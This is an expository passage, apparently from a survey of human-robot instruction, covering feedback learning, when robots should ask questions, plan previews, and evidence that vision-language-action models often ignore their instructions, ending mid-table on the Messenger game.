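The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and α sets the size of the change. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(a | s) stops the agent from favouring an action merely because it already takes that action often and so gets more feedback on it. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean, so the algorithm credits their feedback to what the robot was doing a few steps earlier.

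Researchers used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to perform five behaviours. TAMER, an older method, treats feedback as a rating of the action, so an agent can unlearn a behaviour when the trainer praises it less. Trainers normally do this once the agent has learned the behaviour.

COACH is mathematically guaranteed to reach a local optimum if people's feedback follows the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that it can still behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including this one. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three. The workers in the dog study gave feedback with a slider, so the study doesn't directly show that spoken praise follows the same pattern, though it would be odd if people meant "good" differently when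 they said it aloud.

### Following advice at once

Whether people enjoy teaching an agent depends partly on how it uses what they say. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) had 24 people train two agents by voice to rescue an injured person in a Minecraft-based game while avoiding radiation. None of the participants was a machine learning expert; they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

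One agent learned from praise and criticism. People could phrase these as they liked, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. The other agent accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". It obeyed immediately and kept going in that direction for a set number of steps:

S = Δt · U

*Δt* is how long the advice should last, in seconds, and *U* is the number of steps the agent takes per second. At two steps per second, advice that should last 2.5 seconds applies for five steps. The agent also remembered which advice it had followed in each place, and new advice replaced the old. It used ordinary reinforcement learning wherever it had no advice.

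People found the agent that took directions less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer about how it used their input. In the conference version of the paper, Krening and Feigh (2019) report that it also earned more reward and needed less training time. The number of remarks people made didn't differ significantly between the two agents. Participants said they were frustrated by feeling powerless, by complicated instructions, and by agents that were hard to understand or slow to respond, but nobody mentioned training time or reward.

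The agents received different kinds of input, which weakens the comparison. "Left" contains more information than "bad", so some of the difference may come from what people were allowed to say and not from how the agent interpreted it. Krening and Feigh found more direct evidence about interpretation in earlier work, where an agent that followed advice only some of the time frustrated people more because it appeared to ignore them.

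Their simulated teachers were a poor substitute for people. One gave advice at random moments, 20% of the time. With this teacher, an agent that followed each piece of advice for five steps did worse than one that followed it for a single step, because it kept walking into walls and the teacher took many rounds to correct it. A person would presumably correct it immediately. When given two well-chosen pieces of advice, "down" and then "right", the five-step agent completed the task by the shortest route on every attempt. Researchers who tested only with the random teacher might have rejected the better design.

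### Deciding when to ask

A robot that never asks questions can do the wrong thing without warning, but asking about everything is tiresome. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. In their example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

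KnowNo has a language model list four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick the correct option and reads the probability of each letter. It uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would make comparisons between sentences misleading.

These probabilities can't be taken at face value, since language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo therefore uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set a threshold. Researchers collect *N* example situations in which they know the right answer, and compute a score for each:

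κᵢ = 1 − (the model's probability for the right answer in example *i*)

A high score means the model gave the right answer little credit. They then choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

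Here is an example with invented numbers and only nine calibration examples, far fewer than a real system would need. Suppose the model gave the right answers these probabilities:

0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30, 0.12

For a success rate of 80%, ε is 0.2 and *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. For a success rate of 90%, *k* is 9 and the ninth-lowest score is 0.88, so the threshold falls to 0.12.

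Now a person says "Put the mug on the shelf" in a kitchen with two mugs and two shelves. This example leaves out the fifth option to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Option | Probability | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Blue mug, lower shelf | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| B. Blue mug, upper shelf | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| C. White mug, lower shelf | 0.13 | no | yes |
| D. White mug, upper shelf | 0.07 | no | no |

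The robot has to ask more questions to reach a higher success rate. At 80%, it only has to ask which shelf the person means. At 90%, it also has to ask about the mug. If the person had said "the blue mug, on the lower shelf" and option A had scored 0.94, the robot would have gone ahead without asking at either setting.

### What the guarantee covers

The right option is guaranteed to meet the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − ε. In its basic form, this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that researchers might have collected, so an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which gives a success rate of at least 1 − ε for 99% of such sets.

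The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but such a model spreads its probability over many options, so the threshold drops and the robot asks more often. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the average number of options left would be as small as possible. Ren and colleagues report that, across several simulated and real robots, their method reached the chosen success rate with 10–24% less human help than other methods.

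The promised 80% holds only if new situations, including the way people word their requests, come from the same source as the calibration examples. If engineers write the 400 instructions and the robot is then used by an untrained person who asks for "the other one", the 80% no longer applies. The examples need to come from people like the eventual users, in homes like theirs.

The person must also answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step without, for example, dropping the mug. The promised success rate is an average over many requests, so a robot could reach 80% overall while failing most of the time with one person who phrases requests unusually.

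Tasks with several steps need more care, because the robot has more chances to choose wrongly and each choice changes what it sees next. Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole tasks. They base each task's score on the lowest probability the model gave the right answer at any step. This makes the threshold low enough to keep the right option at every step in the promised share of tasks.

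Another limit is that the 20% counts two kinds of failure alike. If the robot lists two options and the right one is missing, the person notices and stops the robot. But if only a single wrong option is left, the robot carries it out without asking. The person in the kitchen would much prefer the first kind of failure.

### Showing the plan first

A person can catch a confident mistake if the robot shows what it is about to do. SHRIMP displays its plan as a row of blocks. A block such as "pick and place" expands into nine smaller steps, including moving the hand, closing the gripper and letting go. People can step through the plan in the simulator, reorder the steps, change a position or reword their request.

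Schroder and colleagues had 35 participants each do the same task with three versions of the system, in varying order, with up to ten minutes for each. One version hid the plan, so people could only reword their request. Another showed the main steps but didn't let people open or edit them. The full version let people do both.

People felt more in control with the full version than with the version that hid the plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale). They also found the robot easier to understand (4.77 against 4.34 out of seven). Showing the main steps without letting people edit them made no significant difference to either rating. Some people used the plan to see how the system had interpreted their words, then improved their request. Others preferred not to use words, and one found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it.

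But the full version didn't significantly improve how much of the task people completed. It also took more effort, with a workload score of 37.9 against 29.9 for the version that only showed the main steps. This difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where one participant called the editing unnecessary because the positions were already right. People revised their plans about seven times with the full version and just under four times with the others. All three versions scored below average for usability.

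So people felt more in control without measurably getting more done. A rating of "perceived control" therefore doesn't by itself show that users can direct a robot. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of the simulator, because people could use it in all three versions. A preview that stopped a real arm from knocking a kettle off the worktop would be valuable even if it didn't make anyone's instructions clearer.

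### Telling the teacher what the robot is unsure about

Sometimes the robot doesn't know which question to ask, because it doesn't know what it has failed to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. For example, a person might guide a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table, while concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In successive demonstrations, the arm passes a laptop at distances of 10, 30 and 50 cm. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were too busy with the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations alone can't show which.

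The method, ASQ, measures how much each feature varies. If the hand's height above the table was 9, 10 and 11 cm, its variance is 1, compared with 400 for the distance to the laptop. Some features vary more than others anyway, so ASQ compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or didn't attend to it. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

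Twelve people with moderate robot experience, averaging 4.2 on a seven-point scale, tried this with a real arm. Each person gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of path, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best.

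| What the person got first | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A look at the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and it was small. Much of the improvement came about because the robot, having asked about the laptop, could give the laptop distances in the new demonstrations more weight and the other features less. When the researchers turned this weighting off, the average change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. In the unguided condition, though, a real robot would have no basis for the weighting, because it would have no information about what the person had been thinking about.

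The explanation did change how people acted. After hearing it, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named. After watching the robot, they often picked the wrong feature, even though the researchers had told them all four goals beforehand. Similarly, in the FLEX phone example, the robot's behaviour gave the person no sign of what it had failed to learn.

The explanations in this experiment were always correct because the researchers chose them. A robot that named the wrong feature would direct people's attention to the wrong place. Five of the twelve participants preferred the explanations, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Workload was about the same in all three conditions.

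### When a question is worth asking

A robot could weigh the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake. If its best guess is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · L > c

If answering a question takes the person five seconds and fetching the wrong mug wastes a minute, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 5/60, or about 8%. If a mistake would put a metal bowl in the microwave, the harm is so much greater that the robot should ask even when it is nearly certain it is right.

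The rule assumes that every question gets a useful answer, but some may not. Thomason and colleagues' agent asked many questions, and most of its conversations still didn't end with the right task. The rule also needs an accurate value for *p*, which language models can't be relied on to supply. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating the threshold instead, but it uses one failure rate for everything, so a misplaced mug counts the same as a fire. An engineer could set a lower rate for risky actions, but would need separate calibration examples for them.

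Frustration is harder to include in the formula. Krening and Feigh's participants disliked agents that were slow to act on what they said, and a question delays the action too. But someone who finds the white mug on the shelf for the third time is also likely to feel ignored. A short question that narrows the options, such as "the upper shelf or the lower one?", probably frustrates people much less than an open one.

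No confidence threshold will make the robot ask when it is confident but wrong. It could instead outline its chosen mug on a screen, or point at it, and pause for a second before picking it up. A person who is looking then only has to glance at the choice if it is right, and has a chance to say "no, the blue one" if it is wrong.

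## Do agents that follow instructions really use the words?

Saying "no, the blue one" helps only if those words affect what the robot does, and a robot can succeed at most of its tasks without using words. Suppose that in every recording used to train the kitchen robot, a mug stood on the worktop and the robot put it on the shelf. The robot could learn to do this whenever it sees the mug. It would then succeed when told "put the mug on the shelf", but it would also put the mug on the shelf when told "leave the mug alone".

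*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, with a generic command such as "do something". A version of the VLA π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts at LIBERO's Object tasks, where the robot puts a grocery item in a basket, but in only 5.4% of attempts at the Goal tasks.

Researchers say a policy has learned a shortcut when it succeeds by relying on a pattern in the training data instead of using the instruction or the image as intended.

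### How much an instruction can add

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this kind of failure with a short argument from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a scene *o*, the uncertainty about which instruction *ℓ* goes with it is

H(ℓ | o) = −Σ p(ℓ | o) · log₂ p(ℓ | o)

averaged over all the scenes in the training data. Now suppose that someone sees the recorded action *a* as well as the scene. The action often gives away something about the instruction, so the uncertainty falls to H(ℓ | o, a). The size of the fall is the information that the action and the instruction share beyond what the scene already shows:

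I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a)

This quantity is the same in both directions, so it is also the amount that the instruction adds about the action once the robot has the image. Uncertainty about a choice of sentences can't be negative, which means that H(ℓ | o, a) is at least 0. Therefore

I(a; ℓ | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

An instruction can't add more about the action than the image leaves open about the instruction.

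If each scene in the training data appears with only one instruction, that instruction has a probability of 1 given the scene, and the uncertainty about it is −1 · log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A policy that ignores the words can then predict the recorded actions as well as one that uses them, so training does not push the robot to use them.

If half the recordings of a scene show the mug going to the shelf and the other half show it going to the sink, the uncertainty is

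−½ · log₂ ½ − ½ · log₂ ½ = 1 bit

The instruction can now add up to 1 bit of information. It adds the full bit when the hand turns towards the shelf or the sink, because that movement shows which task the robot is doing. While the hand is still reaching for the mug, the instruction adds nothing, because both tasks need the same movement. An uneven split between the tasks also lowers the limit. With nine shelf recordings for every sink recording, it is only 0.47 bits, and a policy that always chooses the shelf is right 90% of the time.

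Rewording the instructions raises the uncertainty about the sentence without making the words more useful. If the recordings use four equally common ways of asking for the mug to go on the shelf, that uncertainty is 2 bits, but the words carry 0 bits of information about the action because all four sentences call for the same one. The uncertainty is only an upper limit on the information the words could add, and the true amount may be much lower.

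The argument is also about the training data, not the finished policy. When the words add no information, a policy that uses them and one that ignores them fit the recordings equally well, so training could produce either.

Robot data tends to be close to the zero-bit case because, as Lian and colleagues point out, an operator usually performs one task repeatedly in a fixed scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, note that each recording pairs a long series of images and actions with a single sentence. At ten images per second, a 20-second recording would have 200 images and one instruction. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

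### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how much instructions helped by training the same kind of model with and without them. They compared the two versions on 24 simulated tabletop tasks and on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. On the tabletop tasks, the model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the model that also had instructions.

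| Part of LIBERO | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene has only one task. In Goal, several tasks share a scene, so a bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove. Goal has ten tasks, and 9.8% is about what a robot would get by picking one at random. This is what we would expect from the argument above.

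A third comparison is less clear. On two large collections of recordings from real robots, the training error was 0.13 for the model without instructions and 0.08 for the model with them. Lian and colleagues consider these figures comparable and conclude that shortcuts exist even in varied data. But 0.13 is more than 60% higher than 0.08, so the instructions apparently helped the model fit the data. The model without instructions failed almost completely in a simulator that looked different from its training data.

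These experiments show that a robot doesn't need the words for most of these tasks, but a robot trained with words might still use them even when the image would have been enough. To find out, researchers have to show the robot a familiar scene and give it an instruction that conflicts with what it usually does there.

### Moving the object or changing the request

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters LIBERO's tasks and concludes that scores above 90% on the originals largely reflect memorised mappings. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official LIBERO-PRO test separately changes the objects, their positions, the wording and the task, with 200 attempts for each type of change in each part of LIBERO. The position and task tests are especially informative about grounding because a robot that repeats what it did in training fails both. The position test swaps the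 requested object with another one and keeps the instruction, while the task test keeps the scene and changes the request.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran both tests on six VLAs.

| VLA | Original tasks | Object moved | Request changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
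| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |

The drops are so large that small differences in method hardly matter, though the first column includes the Long tasks and the other two don't. Some of the failures have nothing to do with words. In six of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks with moved objects, no policy or remedy the researchers tried succeeded, even though some nearly always reached the right object.

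*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests VLAs under seven types of change, including changes to the camera, the lighting, the layout and the wording of instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.5% of attempts with altered instructions, compared with 56.4% when the camera changed. The 79.5% is an average across several sets of tasks. With altered instructions, the model scored 99.0% on the Object tasks, where it could do without the words, but only 53.2% on the Goal tasks, where it needed them. A high score on reworded instructions can therefore mean either that the robot understood them or that it didn't use them, because new wording doesn't affect a robot that ignores its instructions.

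Newer models score higher on such tests, but it is still unclear whether they use the words. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent model, ABot-M0, scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. On the variants that alter the instruction, it scores 83.86%. The paper cautions that this doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

Words can also affect how a robot arm moves without being tied to an object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with a red and a blue object, one above the other. In training, "red" went with a downward movement. The researchers then put the red object on top and measured how often three VLAs grasped the correct object.

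| VLA | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" (now below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

When the instruction named a colour, GR00T-N1.6 was right 5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the word clearly influenced its choice, but in the wrong way. It had apparently learned to move down when told "red". Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction was, which explains its high scores for "top" and "red". Anyone who tested it with only those two words would have concluded that it understood both.

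### Two ways to reach for the wrong thing

A success rate doesn't show where the gripper went, so Zhang and colleagues recorded where it first closed in five of LIBERO's Object tasks. The instruction in each task names a grocery item, such as alphabet soup or butter, that was always in the same place in the training recordings. They call this the item's training place.

They first kept a familiar scene but asked for a different item in it, choosing scenes where that item wasn't where it had stood in training. The hand could then go to three informative places: where the scene's usual task would take it, the requested item's training position, or the item's current position.

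| VLA | Attempts | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested item's training place | Requested item itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models took a scene shortcut. They did what they had always done in that scene, and the new request made little or no difference. The three π models took an instruction shortcut. The robot's behaviour changed with the words, but it reached for a remembered place instead of an object in view. A kitchen robot with this shortcut, asked for "the mug", would reach for the spot where mugs used to stand.

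The information bound doesn't rule out an instruction shortcut, because here the words do add information about the action. The problem is that the training scenes vary too little. If the mug is always in the same place during training, the word "mug" is enough to determine where to reach, so the robot doesn't need to find the mug in the image.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the position test, swapping the requested item with another. The five models other than π0.5 closed the gripper where the requested item had been during training in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the item itself. π0.5 went to the training position in 121 of 200 attempts and to the moved item in 42.

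### Locating the object but reaching elsewhere

π0.5 sometimes reached the moved item, so the researchers checked whether it could still find the item in the image. Inside a VLA, both the instruction and the images become tokens, and attention weights determine how much each token takes in from the others. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the tokens of an object's name paid to each part of the image, before and after they moved the object.

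Attention followed the object in PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which developers built all three π models, and in π0.5. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine objects, attention on the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image. In the four other VLAs measured, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability before their training on LIBERO, so general robot training probably damaged it.

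π0.5 therefore seemed to locate the object while its arm usually went elsewhere. *Point What You Mean* had found a similar gap between separate models, with VLMs locating objects that policies failed to reach. Here the gap appears inside a single model.

Attention doesn't prove that the model uses what it has located, though. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues blocked, one at a time, the two routes by which an instruction can influence an action. On the grounding route, the image tokens take in the instruction, and the part of the network that produces movements then reads those tokens. On the direct route, that part reads the instruction itself. The researchers blocked each route by setting its attention weights to zero, leaving the instruction and the images unchanged.

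| Route blocked in π0.5 | First closed on the moved item | First closed at the training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Each row covers 200 attempts with a moved item. The count of 29 is lower than the earlier 42 because two of the five tasks put the moved item where another item had been during training, and a robot might close its hand there out of habit. The first column leaves out these cases, while the last column counts completed tasks of all five kinds.

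Blocking the grounding route eliminated all 29 successful reaches, so the model had been using the object's location to guide the arm. Blocking the direct route more than doubled successful reaches. The same sentence was therefore pulling the arm towards the object by the grounding route and towards the old place by the direct route, and the pull towards the old place was usually stronger. In a repeat of the experiment with 250 attempts per condition, successful reaches again fell to 0 with the grounding route blocked and roughly doubled, from 35 to 71, with the direct route blocked.

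Another experiment showed that the direct route carries an item's location from training. In a scene where the task was to pick up orange juice, the researchers blocked the grounding route and gave the direct route an instruction for a different item. In all 50 attempts, the hand went to where that item had been during training.

None of this was visible in the original scenes, because when an object is in its usual place, locating it and using its memorized position lead to the same movement. π0.5 still reached the right item in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, and in 213 of 250 with the grounding route blocked.

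By the same strict count, blocking the routes in π0 produced almost no reaches to the moved item, at most 2 in any set of 200 or 250 attempts. So although both models usually returned to the old place, π0 seems to have lost track of the object, while π0.5 located it but went elsewhere. The routes aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the action part reads them. The experiment also covered only two models in detail, both in simulation with one kind of arm.

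### Correcting the movement as the robot acts

If one route helps and the other hurts, the obvious correction is to strengthen the first and weaken the second. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). At each step from random noise to a finished movement, π0.5 predicts a direction *v*. PSG also computes the direction that the model would predict with each route blocked, and takes the differences:

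v_g = v − v(grounding blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

These measure what each route contributes to the movement. PSG then replaces the prediction with

v′ = v + 5 · v_g − v_d

As an invented example in one dimension, let positive numbers mean movement towards the mug and negative numbers movement towards its old place. The model predicts −1. With the grounding route blocked it would predict −1.4, and with the direct route blocked, 0.2. So v_g = 0.4 and v_d = −1.2, and the corrected value is

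−1 + 5 · 0.4 − (−1.2) = 2.2

The hand now moves towards the mug, and nobody had to tell the system where the mug was.

On LIBERO's ten Object tasks with moved items, PSG raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 reached the right item from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The clearest case is the moved milk, which π0.5 never reached in 50 attempts without PSG but reached in 46 with it. PSG doesn't retrain anything, so the robot already had the skill it needed.

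The researchers chose the weights 5 and 1 partly on tasks and starting positions that also appear in the test. On the test attempts that shared neither, success still about doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. Success fell slightly on the original tasks, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and on LIBERO-Plus's layout test, from 85.8% to 82.5%. Each prediction takes about a quarter of a second instead of a sixth.

PSG can only amplify grounding that already exists. It made no difference for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew hardly more attention to the bottle than other items' names did. In another test with Object items, PSG raised the number of reaches from 16 to 67 of 143 when the item had moved 20 to 30 cm, but only from 0 to 17 of 246 when it had moved further.

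A simpler form of guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the whole instruction and exaggerates the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, CAG, and found that it can make performance worse because it strengthens both routes. When the alphabet soup was moved, CAG reduced successful reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The hand usually reached for the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

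### Changing the training instead

Lian and colleagues regard ambiguous training scenes as the fundamental remedy. If the same worktop appears in some recordings with the mug going to the shelf and in others with it going to the sink, the robot can't choose correctly without the words. Such data had the intended effect in LIBERO Goal, where success depended almost entirely on having the instruction. But it isn't enough on its own, since π0.5 also learned the Goal tasks and still took an instruction shortcut in the Object tasks. To prevent both shortcuts, developers would need to vary the requests within each scene and the positions of the objects between scenes. Paraphrasing the instructions does neither. Other methods add counterfactual examples, which pair a familiar scene with a different request and the action it calls for.

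Collecting or relabeling recordings on the scale that VLAs need is expensive, mostly because of the human work involved. A household could do a small part of this work without technical knowledge. Someone teaching the robot by demonstration can move the mug between demonstrations and alternate between two requests.

Lian and colleagues' own method, LangForce, tries to get more out of existing recordings. During training, the model predicts the action twice, once from the image alone and once from the image and the instruction. An extra term rewards it when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does:

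log p(ℓ | o, a) − log p(ℓ | o)

Success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A real arm asked to pick up one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. With a block in red, a colour missing from its training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, up from 2. The method requires somewhat more computation during training but doesn't slow the robot's reactions. In principle, it needs some ambiguity in the data. If the image already makes the instruction certain, both logarithms are 0 and the action can't make the instruction any easier to guess.

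Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace the problem to the action part, which is untrained when developers attach it to a trained vision-language model. They argue that it quickly learns visual shortcuts, and that training then damages the vision-language model as well. They therefore train the action part first on images and movements, without words, and add instructions in a second stage, when it can already produce sensible movements. The idea is that the action part no longer has to learn how to move and how to use instructions at the same time.

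In Xu and colleagues' own tests on LIBERO-PRO, the best version of APT averaged 27%, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. On the Spatial tasks, LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the request changed (48% against 1%) but worse when objects moved (11% against 20%). The researchers suggest that a model trained to depend heavily on words may pay too little attention to the layout.

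Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results for APT. They also tested RSS, the method from *Stable Language Guidance*, which combines extra training with guidance at run time.

| Policy | Needs training | Original tasks | Object moved | Request changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | no | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG | no | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with PSG | no | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
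| RSS | yes | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |
| APT | yes | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |

The two studies disagree too much to combine, so comparisons are mainly useful within one study. On the Spatial tasks with changed requests, Xu and colleagues measured 1% for π0.5, while Zhang and colleagues measured 54.8%. The reason for the difference is unclear. In both studies, even the best method fails more than half the time once the object has moved or the request has changed.

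### What a teacher can find out

A person in the kitchen can test the robot with two objects and a few requests, without masking attention weights. Suppose the mug was on the left and the kettle on the right in all the training recordings, and the usual task in this scene was to pick up the mug. The person asks for each object in turn, then swaps their positions and asks again. The table shows which object the robot would take.

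| Layout | Request | With a scene shortcut | With an instruction shortcut | With grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | "the mug" | mug | mug | mug |
| Usual | "the kettle" | mug | kettle | kettle |
| Swapped | "the mug" | kettle | kettle | mug |
| Swapped | "the kettle" | kettle | mug | kettle |

A demonstration of only the first row can't show whether a robot uses the words, because every robot passes it. The second row exposes the scene shortcut, but a robot with an instruction shortcut still passes. Someone who watches that robot pick up the mug and then the kettle on request would reasonably believe that it understands both words, and only the swap shows that it doesn't. Real robots are less consistent than the ones in the table, as π0.5 was, so the person would have to repeat each request several times.

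The result also shows whether rewording is worth trying. If the robot has a scene shortcut, "the mug", "the blue mug" and "the cup next to the toaster" all produce the same movement. A spoken correction that only replaces one instruction with another fails for the same reason. Many people would probably keep rephrasing anyway, since participants in the SHRIMP study kept rewording requests when the wording wasn't the problem.

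With an instruction shortcut, some new wordings do change what the robot does, which may be more confusing. After the swap, the person could get the mug by asking for the kettle. Someone who discovered this by accident might conclude that the robot had mixed up the two names and try to teach it the right ones, although the robot's mistake is about places. Putting the mug back where it usually stands would work better.

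Showing the teacher which parts of the image the robot links to a word wouldn't necessarily help either. With π0.5, such a display would often have highlighted the right can for "soup" while the arm went to the wrong place. To be useful, a preview has to show where the hand is about to go.

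## What do video games show about grounding?

To keep a robot from learning shortcuts, developers need to vary the requests and move the objects, which is slow work in a real kitchen. Games offer many worlds full of objects, and mistakes in them do little harm. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) points out that if an agent crashes a spaceship, someone can restart the game. In games built for research, a program can also read the exact state of the world and check whether the agent lifted the green cube. Commercial games rarely allow this. They also keep running while the agent decides what to do, and each copy needs a graphics processor, so researchers can't run thousands at once.

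Games also have grounding problems that a kitchen doesn't. Some contain invented objects, such as a "xeno-zapper". Many instructions refer to buttons or lines of text in menus. A name can also change its meaning between games, so a goblin might be an enemy in one and a shopkeeper in another. The agent can't tell which it is by looking at the goblin and has to find out from the rules.

### Reading the rules before acting

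Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) built the game *RTFM* ("Read to Fight Monsters") around this problem. The agent moves around a small grid with two monsters and two weapons. It receives a goal and a page of rules that change with every game.

In one game, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent has to learn from the rules that goblins belong to this team, and notice that one of the monsters on the grid is a fire goblin. It then has to read that "fanatical" weapons beat fire monsters, pick up the fanatical sword and attack the goblin. If it takes the other weapon or fights the other monster, it loses. In the next game, goblins may be on a different team and fire monsters may have a different weakness. The test games used assignments of monsters, teams and weapons that never occurred in training, so memorising the training assignments did not help.

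In the simplest version, the researchers' model won 83% of games with unseen rules. Versions with one part removed won about 49%, typically by picking up a random weapon and attacking the right monster. The full game has moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied sentences. The model couldn't learn it directly, so the researchers added one difficulty at a time. On the larger grid, it then won 43% of games with unseen rules, whereas people could win consistently. The results also varied a lot between training runs.

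RTFM did not require the agent to learn which object a word refers to, which is one part of grounding. The grid square with the goblin contained the word "goblin", so the agent could match it to the same word in the rules.

### Learning which symbol is the enemy

Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed that help. In their game, Messenger, the agent must collect a message from one character or object and deliver it to another without touching an enemy. Each of the 12 kinds of character or object appears on the grid as an arbitrary symbol. A manual in ordinary English describes their roles but doesn't specify what each symbol represents. Crowdworkers wrote the descriptions, so a plane may be an "aircraft" in one manual and a "flying machine" in another.

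The researchers' model, EMMA, uses attention to decide which description belongs to which symbol. It turns each symbol *e* into a query vector *qₑ*, and each description *i* into a key vector *kᵢ* and a value vector *vᵢ*. The key is for matching, and the value carries what the description tells the agent about the role. EMMA then computes

γᵢ = softmax(qₑ · kᵢ / √d),  xₑ = Σᵢ γᵢ vᵢ

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights γ add up to 1, and *xₑ* replaces the symbol on the grid.

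Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled scores for one symbol are 3, 1 and 0.

| Description | Score | Weight | Role in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The wizard is a deadly opponent" | 3 | 84% | enemy |
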